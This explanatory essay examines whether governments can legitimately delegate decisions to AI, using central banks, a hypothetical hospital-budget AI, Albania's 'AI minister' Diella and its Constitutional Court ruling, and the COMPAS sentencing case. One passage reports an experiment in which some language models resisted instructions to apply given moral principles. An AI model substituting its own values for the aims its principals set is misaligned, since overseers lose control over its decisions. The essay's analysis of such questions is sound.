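Democracies already leave some important decisions to unelected experts, and central banks are probably the best-known case. The Bank of England sets interest rates without asking ministers, but its main job is to keep inflation at the 2 per cent target the government sets. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor has to explain why in an open letter to the chancellor. The bank publishes how each member of its rate-setting committee voted, and members answer questions in Parliament. They serve fixed terms, so the government can choose someone else when a term ends. In extreme circumstances, the Treasury can temporarily take back control of interest rates.

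These limits let people judge the bank without understanding its models. When British inflation passed 11 per cent in October 2022, anyone could see that it was far above the target. The hospital resolution covers the whole budget and sets no target, so people can't judge the AI in the same way. The AI could answer a committee's questions, but it has no job or reputation to lose, so a named official would have to take responsibility for its answers.

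A statute that gave the AI limited powers could therefore leave parliament with more control than a resolution that formally gives the AI none. When parliament delegates by law, it can specify what it is handing over, for how long and on what terms. It never has to specify any of this if it just follows the AI's advice.

Caputo's *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) recommends learning from administrative law, which governs public agencies. The paper is mainly about using AI to govern other AI, but its comparison also applies to hospitals. Agencies know more about their subjects than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and they may not pursue the goals they were given. Administrative law therefore has rules about when a legislature may delegate, what it may delegate, and which procedures keep an agency to its purpose.

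But expertise is not the only reason central banks have power. A common argument for their independence is that politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and deal with the inflation later. Parliament could make a similar argument about hospitals, because members may protect a failing ward in a district they need to win. This would be a good reason to give the decision to someone who isn't seeking votes, but that could be an independent commission of doctors instead of the AI.

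Higher interest rates tend to help savers and hurt borrowers, so even experts with a narrow mandate can have some choice about whose interests matter more. A hospital budget involves many more such choices.

### Could citizens set the aims and leave the means to the AI?

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Thomas Christiano proposes a way to use experts without being ruled by them. Citizens should choose society's aims, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Citizens wouldn't need much technical knowledge, and they would remain in charge because everyone else would work towards their aims. The hospital AI looks well suited to this arrangement, since the strongest evidence of its ability concerns predicting the effects of different policies.

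Suppose parliament tells the AI to save as many lives as it can and to keep maternity care close to home. The AI finds two affordable budgets. One closes a rural maternity unit and saves 12 more stroke patients a year. The other keeps the unit open, which spares 500 mothers a year an extra 40 minutes of travel. Even if the AI's predictions are perfect, parliament's instructions don't settle which budget to choose. If the AI closes the unit, it has made a decision about aims that parliament never made, namely that saving one life justifies about 42 longer journeys.

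Parliament could tell the AI in advance how many longer journeys one life is worth, but members may not know what they think until they see the results. People often discover their aims by looking at what it would take to achieve them. A figure that seemed reasonable in committee might lead to the closure of every small hospital in the mountains, and members might then realise that they also care whether a region has any hospital at all.

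The means the AI recommends can also be wrong in themselves. If parliament asked for shorter waiting lists, the AI might recommend refusing operations to everyone over 85. Parliament could forbid this, but only if it anticipated the recommendation.

It would be better for the AI to prepare several budgets and show what each would do, then let members choose. Parliament would then decide how to weigh lives against journeys. The AI would still have some power, because it would pick perhaps five budgets out of many thousands. Members should therefore be able to ask for others.

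Christiano's division also works only if the AI follows the aims it receives. Engel describes an experiment he ran with Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In one, saving five patients meant losing another who would otherwise have survived. Answers from the language model Claude leaned strongly against sacrificing the one patient, while those from Gemini, Llama and Mistral leaned towards it. The researchers then told the models which moral principles to apply. Gemini followed these instructions well, Mistral followed them somewhat, Llama's answers barely changed, and it was hard to get Claude to decide by total benefit.

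The experiment dates from 2025, so newer models may follow such instructions better. A ministry could test this by giving the hospital AI opposite priorities and seeing whether its budgets changed as they should.

### Who should set an AI's values?

No parliament could give instructions for every case, so the AI's own values will affect some of its recommendations. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum compare two ways of choosing those values: an epistocratic approach, in which the designers rely on moral experts or philosophical theories, and a democratic approach, in which the people the AI affects decide.

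Steingrüber and Baum point out that reasonable people disagree about morality, so nobody can be sure which values are correct. They think certainty would justify building those values into an AI. Supporters of democracy hope to make up for the lack of certainty by giving everyone a say. Estlund thinks certainty wouldn't be enough, because even a true doctrine can't justify power over people who reasonably doubt it.

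Steingrüber and Baum think that an AI's values usually raise a problem of coercion rather than authority. A self-driving car that won't go above a certain speed doesn't order its passenger to slow down, because it simply drives slowly. If this coerces her, the people who chose the car's values are doing the coercing. To turn this into a case for the democratic approach, its supporters would have to show four things:

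1. People can be coerced through an AI's values.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. An epistocratic approach could not prevent unjustified coercion.

The two philosophers see problems with all four claims. For example, a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce someone who can easily use another assistant or buy the meat herself. So experts could prevent coercion by ensuring that people can choose between AI systems with different values. Democratic procedures also depend on moral assumptions that some people may reasonably reject, such as that votes should be equal. And if people disagree deeply, the few values they all accept may not be enough to guide an AI.

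Switching to another system doesn't help in the hospital case, because a country has one public hospital budget and a mother can't choose a version of it that keeps her local unit open. She also has to pay taxes towards it, and the police will remove her if she occupies the unit. This makes it much easier to show that a governing AI's values can coerce people than that a shopping assistant's can.

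Experts might instead try to justify the coercion with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which Steingrüber and Baum discuss. Under this rule, you score an option according to each moral theory, multiply each score by the probability that the theory is correct, and add up the results. Suppose the ministry's philosophers give a 60 per cent probability to a theory on which the closure scores +10, and 40 per cent to one on which it scores −20. The total is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If keeping the unit open scores zero on both theories, it should stay open. If the probabilities were 70 and 30 per cent, the total would be +1 and the unit should close. Someone has to choose these probabilities and scores, and a midwife could reasonably choose different ones.

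Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone and suggest combining them. They divide the work into finding the relevant reasons, measuring how strong each one is, and putting them together. This could work better for hospitals than dividing aims from means. Doctors, midwives and the AI could all suggest what a budget should take into account. Parliament would decide in public how much each consideration mattered, and the AI would work out the resulting budget. Members who disliked the result could change the weights, but they would have to defend the new ones to voters and apply them to every district, including their own.

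## Judging real cases of AI in government

The hospital AI is invented, so its abilities and legal position are whatever the example makes them. Real systems are harder to judge, partly because politicians exaggerate what the systems do. A prime minister may announce that an AI will make decisions that his officials actually continue to make. Officials may also come to depend on a program even though everyone calls it just an aid. Anyone judging a real case has to find out separately what the government promised, what the system did, and who could overrule it.

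### Albania's minister for public tenders

In January 2025 the Albanian government added a virtual assistant to e-Albania, the website where people get official documents and services. It appeared as a woman in traditional costume, and its name, Diella, is the feminine form of the Albanian word for sun. Microsoft helped with the project, according to Courthouse News' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025).

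That September Edi Rama, starting his fourth term as prime minister, presented Diella as a minister. He said the AI would make all decisions on public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, and that the tenders would then be "100 per cent corruption-free". Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025) explains why the promise was attractive. Albania ranked 80th out of 180 countries in Transparency International's corruption index. The mayor of Tirana, a former close associate of Rama, had spent months in pretrial detention on suspicion of corruption in public contracts.

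The legal documents provided for much less. President Bajram Begaj signed one decree appointing Rama and another appointing his cabinet, and both made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister of artificial intelligence. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described Diella's job as overseeing public procurement, the process by which a government buys goods and services. Rama had promised that the AI would make the decisions itself, but an overseer checks decisions that other people make.

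On 18 September the avatar addressed parliament by video. Koha's *“Diella” speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave it the floor on the grounds that the decree had made Diella part of his own responsibilities. The avatar said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", according to Channels TV's *‘I’m Not Here To Replace People,’ Albania’s AI Minister Speaks To Parliament*. This is hard to reconcile with Rama's promise, because an AI that decided every tender would replace the officials who decide them now.

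### What Diella has done

The government's website credited Diella, the assistant on e-Albania, with 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and with 36,000 documents that carried its digital seal. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* quotes the website's description of Diella's mission as a minister of state: to make public services easier to reach, digitise state documents and processes, and bring AI into the country's most important sectors. The description doesn't mention awarding contracts.

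By November 2026 a new version let people ask for what they needed in ordinary language. Rama advertised it with a video of a grandfather using the website, and Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama* reports that the system could provide 19 services by spoken request. That month the avatar also presented a reform of centralised procurement. According to the avatar's script in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, there had been more than 3 million interactions since the launch, over 160,000 sealed documents and about 20,000 interactions a day. The script describes Diella's task as helping to transform public procurement.

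Producing a certificate is useful but involves very little power. The law already settles who is entitled to one, so the system only has to find the right form and fill it in. Choosing between two bids for a motorway involves more power, because the rules leave more to judgment and the loser may go out of business. Since the government's figures count conversations and documents, they can't show whether Diella has ever chosen a winning bid, or how often officials have accepted its analysis of one.

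### Would an honest machine have a right to award contracts?

Rama's main argument for Diella was that it would be honest, not that it would know more than officials. In Dahl's terms, he was claiming that it had the virtue of a good guardian.

Honesty, like knowledge, doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to govern. A scrupulous accountant has no right to award a ministry's contracts just because the people there take bribes. Rama could reply that Diella didn't need a right of its own, because a government can lend its power to an office and then look for an honest candidate to fill it. That is a better argument, provided the law allows the government to lend this power and the candidate is honest.

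Diella's popularity on e-Albania is no evidence that it is honest. A proper test would give Diella and experienced procurement officials the same few hundred old tenders, including some that courts later found to be rigged, and compare which bids they chose and which frauds they detected. The testers would also have to check whether Diella favoured companies with friends in the government.

Even a system that passed this test might not stop corruption, because somebody has to set its criteria. Suppose two companies bid to build a road. Company A asks for €10 million, and its plan scores 70 out of 100 for quality. Company B asks for €12 million and scores 95. Under one common formula, the cheapest bid gets 100 points for price and other bids get proportionally fewer, so A gets 100 and B gets 83. If price counts for 70 per cent of the total and quality for 30, A wins by 91 points to 87. If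 they count equally, B wins by 89 to 85.

Diella could apply either formula without taking a bribe, but an official who knew what his friends would bid could choose the formula that suited them. He could also require ten years' experience building coastal roads, knowing that only his cousin's company had it, and Diella would then award the contract to that company.

The people who control the system could also change it. At a conference in Berlin in October 2025, Rama said of Diella, half jokingly, "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father." A businesswoman who had paid for the opposition's campaign would have good reason to want someone else to judge her bid. Her doubt is reasonable enough to count under Estlund's acceptability requirement. A promise from the prime minister wouldn't resolve it, but inspection by outsiders with full access to the system might.

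### The actor's lawsuit and the corruption allegations

Diella's face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, an Albanian film and theatre actor. In February 2026 she sued the cabinet, the state agency for digital services, a state-owned company and Rama himself. According to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026), Bisha agreed to be the face of the e-Albania assistant, but she says nobody asked her about being the face of a minister. She wanted the Administrative Court in Tirana to suspend Diella as a minister until its final ruling. A government spokeswoman called the lawsuit "meaningless" but welcomed the chance to settle it in court.

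bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’* (2026) also treats the case as a dispute over the use of her face and voice. It can't decide whether an AI may award contracts, since the government could replace Bisha's face with a drawing and keep the software. But her complaint resembles one that the public could make. People who are happy for a program to help them with forms haven't thereby agreed to let it govern them.

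The allegations of corruption bear more directly on Rama's promise. In January 2026, Sula alleged in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* that Diella had been used to hide a scheme to embezzle public money. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* describes corruption investigations involving Diella's creators. Tirana Times links key institutions behind Albania's digital services to controversy.

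These are allegations, and none of this shows that the software itself favoured anyone. But although Rama had offered Diella as a way to stop relying on the honesty of officials, the public still had to trust whoever bought the software, wrote its instructions and had the passwords. If those people were corrupt, an AI minister could make matters worse, because it would be harder to suspect a machine of taking bribes.

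### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the two decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any law provided for. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its full reasoning on 9 November.

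The court considered three grounds on which it might have reviewed the decrees, and rejected each one:

- It can review general rules in the abstract, without waiting for them to harm somebody. But these provisions were addressed to one person, the prime minister, and the court found that they created no new powers or state structures by themselves.
- It can settle disputes between institutions over their powers. But the 39 members had not shown that anyone had interfered with a power belonging directly to them.
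- It can decide whether somebody is eligible for a constitutional office. But whatever the decrees called Diella, the court found no actual office-holder whose eligibility it could examine.

On the last ground, the judges described Diella as a computer program without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. They also said it was not a ministry, because it had no organisation, no property and no legal responsibility of its own. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes this part of the ruling at length. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports the court as saying that Diella helps to process data faster and more efficiently, especially in procurement.

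Opposition members had complained that a computer program can't be a minister. The court more or less agreed that Diella wasn't one, and concluded that there was no appointment to review. This was awkward for the opposition, because its own argument made Diella harder to challenge in court. Albanian news reports were still calling Diella a minister in November.

The court did set out principles for using AI in government, a question it regarded as unprecedented, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The most important is that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a public power. Powers come from the constitution and the law, and they stay with the institutions and officials the law gives them to. Those officials remain responsible for whatever they do with the help of AI and can't shift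 the blame to the technology.

Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists the conditions the court attached to such uses. The uses need a clear and predictable legal basis, especially if the results may affect people's rights. People and institutions must supervise the system, and the government must keep it secure, protect personal data and guard against discrimination and biased algorithms. It must also be possible to suspend the system if somebody may have manipulated its data.

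Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have examined the opposition's complaint and struck down the provisions. In their view, a minister has to be a human who can bear political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also argued that calling Diella a minister was more than a matter of image, because it conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised.

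Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had said too much. He would have stopped after finding that the provisions weren't general rules, rather than consider grounds the opposition had not raised. He worried that a later court might treat those questions as settled and refuse to hear somebody who wanted to raise them.

### What the ruling left open

The court declined to examine the complaint, which left the decrees in place. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* correctly points out that the court did not confirm that Diella's appointment was constitutional. Only the two dissenting judges addressed whether an AI could be a minister, and they said no.

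The ruling also doesn't establish that Diella met the court's conditions. The judges weren't reviewing a particular tender, and they didn't examine whether officials supervised the system properly, whether it treated bidders equally, or whether its work with procurement data had a clear enough legal basis.

The hardest question the court left open is how far an official may rely on an AI. Suppose Diella ranks the bids for 300 contracts, and an official signs every contract with the top-ranked company without opening a file. She still has the legal power to award the contracts, and the court would hold her responsible for them. Whether Diella has replaced her depends on whether the court meant her legal power or her judgment. If it meant only her legal power, following Diella's ranking every time is compatible with the ruling. The requirement of human supervision suggests a stricter standard,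 but supervision could mean reading every file or only glancing at a monthly report.

The court's principle about responsibility is still valuable. The decrees name Rama as answerable for Diella, so voters know whom to blame if a bridge contract goes to a company that can't build bridges. But the four questions for telling an adviser from a ruler also cover whether officials would refuse bad advice and could give their own reasons for the advice they accept, which no decree can settle in advance.

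A company that lost a tender might one day force a court to decide whether officials had judged the bids themselves or copied Diella's ranking. It could also ask to see how the system had reached that ranking. A convicted man in Wisconsin made a similar complaint about a computer program ten years before Diella.

### How a risk score may influence a prison sentence

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from the COMPAS program, which rated Loomis at high risk of committing another crime. The judge mentioned this rating when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

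Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process. Because the developer kept the program's method secret, he couldn't check whether his scores were accurate. He also said that he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case, whereas the scores were based on how groups of other offenders had behaved. Finally, he objected that the program took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may consider a score when assessing whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it cannot be the deciding factor. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

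The court also required written warnings to judges that the method is a trade secret and that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. The warnings must also state that some studies had raised the question of whether such programs wrongly rate minority offenders as high-risk more often than other offenders, and that nobody had yet checked COMPAS against Wisconsin's population.

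This is close to the principle that the Albanian court announced. The program may inform a decision, but a human official still makes the decision and is responsible for it. The Wisconsin ruling goes further in one respect, because a judge who follows a high score has to be able to defend the sentence without the score.

In practice the rule is hard to apply. Suppose a judge is torn between giving a man probation and sending him to prison for two years. She sees a high score, decides he would be dangerous outside, and sends him to prison. She can list his earlier convictions and his lack of a job as independent reasons, but she knew about both before she saw the score, and they hadn't persuaded her. The score was one factor among several, but without it he would have received probation.

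A court can stop a judge from relying on a score alone, but it can't easily stop the score from making the difference in a close case. There would be little point in showing judges a score that never changed a decision. The trial judge in Loomis's case said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but people are poor at knowing what they would have done with less information.

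An experiment could measure the score's effect on sentences better than asking judges to recall it. Researchers could send 200 judges the same invented case, with a low score in half the files and a high one in the rest. If the judges who saw the high score imposed sentences a year longer on average, that difference would be the effect of the score, whatever reasons the judges wrote down.

The expert/boss objection applies here too. Even if COMPAS predicted crime perfectly, that would not show that a man deserved a longer sentence for crimes he had not yet committed. The state's power to imprison Loomis came from his conviction and the law, and the score was at most a reason to use that power in a particular way. He had good grounds to complain that he could not examine that reason. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS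 was a significant problem in the case.

### Would people accept political decisions by AI?

Diella's 3 million interactions do not show that the public approves of it, because people who need an official document have to use whatever the state provides. Someone who asks Diella for a certificate may be horrified by the idea of its awarding contracts. Surveys and experiments are a more direct way to learn what people think of AI making political decisions.

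In *European Tech Insights 2021*, researchers at Spain's IE University asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that would have access to respondents' data. Among Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour. That isn't good evidence of a majority, because the margin of error would have been nearly 2 percentage points even if all 2,769 respondents had been European. The differences between countries were much larger. Support was 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, while 69 per cent of respondents in Britain and 60 per cent in the United States were opposed.

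For *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an online experiment with 572 people that compared EU policymaking by politicians alone, by AI alone, and by both together. Participants thought the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, gave citizens the most opportunity to take part. They judged the mixed arrangement about as legitimate as the existing one in how it made decisions and in the results it produced. They tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

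The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Replacing some members of parliament with an AI still leaves humans in the other seats, so someone could support that and still reject an AI that rules alone. People fed up with their politicians may also say yes to almost any proposal to have fewer of them. Both studies were published before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so they can't show what people think now that many have used such systems.

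Even a newer survey with much clearer results couldn't show whether rule by AI meets Estlund's requirement, because these surveys count how many people like an arrangement, and the requirement is about whether people with reasonable views could accept a justification for power. The IE question didn't include a justification. Respondents didn't learn who would own the AI, how well it had performed in tests, or why it should have a seat.

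High approval is therefore not enough to meet the requirement. If 90 per cent of Albanians wanted Diella to award every contract, the businesswoman who funded the opposition could still reasonably doubt that Rama's system would treat her fairly. Her doubt would count even if nobody else shared it. Some of the 90 per cent might also want this because they wrongly believe that a computer can't be biased.

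Low approval doesn't show that an arrangement fails the requirement either, since people might reject an AI that passed every fair test just because its voice irritated them.

Surveys would be more useful if they also asked people for their reasons. If 300 out of 1,000 people said they would reject an AI minister, researchers could ask each of them why and then look for evidence on those reasons. Some might object that the prime minister can change the AI, and engineers and lawyers could investigate whether that is true. The objection would matter even if only three people raised it, and a survey is a good way to find such uncommon reasons.

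Approval matters for other reasons. A government that imposes an AI on a hostile public will probably face protests and lose the next election. In Albania, companies that distrusted Diella might stop bidding for contracts, which would raise prices even if it judged the remaining bids honestly. These are reasons to expect trouble, but they would apply just as much to a good policy that people disliked.

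The table applies the checks to Diella as Rama announced it, to Diella as the Constitutional Court described it, and to COMPAS under the rules in *State v. Loomis*.

| Check | Diella as announced | Diella as the court described it | COMPAS after *Loomis* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case for it rest on a right to rule? | Yes, if its honesty is supposed to entitle it to decide | No, it is a tool for officials | No, it gives information to a judge |
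| Could every reasonable view accept the claim made for it? | Doubtful while the prime minister controls it | More likely, if outsiders can check its work | Doubtful while defendants can't examine the method |
| What could supply the authority? | A law that delegated the decisions | The existing powers of officials | The court's existing power to sentence |
| What is the evidence of better judgment? | Use of e-Albania, which doesn't test how well it judges bids | Faster data processing, which isn't the same as better judgment | Predictions based on groups, not yet checked in Wisconsin in 2016 |
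| Which objection matters most? | People who set the rules or run the system could still cheat | Officials might sign whatever it recommends | A secret score can tip a close case |
| Who decides? | Diella, if officials had kept the promise | Officials in law, but their practice is untested | The judge in law, though sometimes because of the score |
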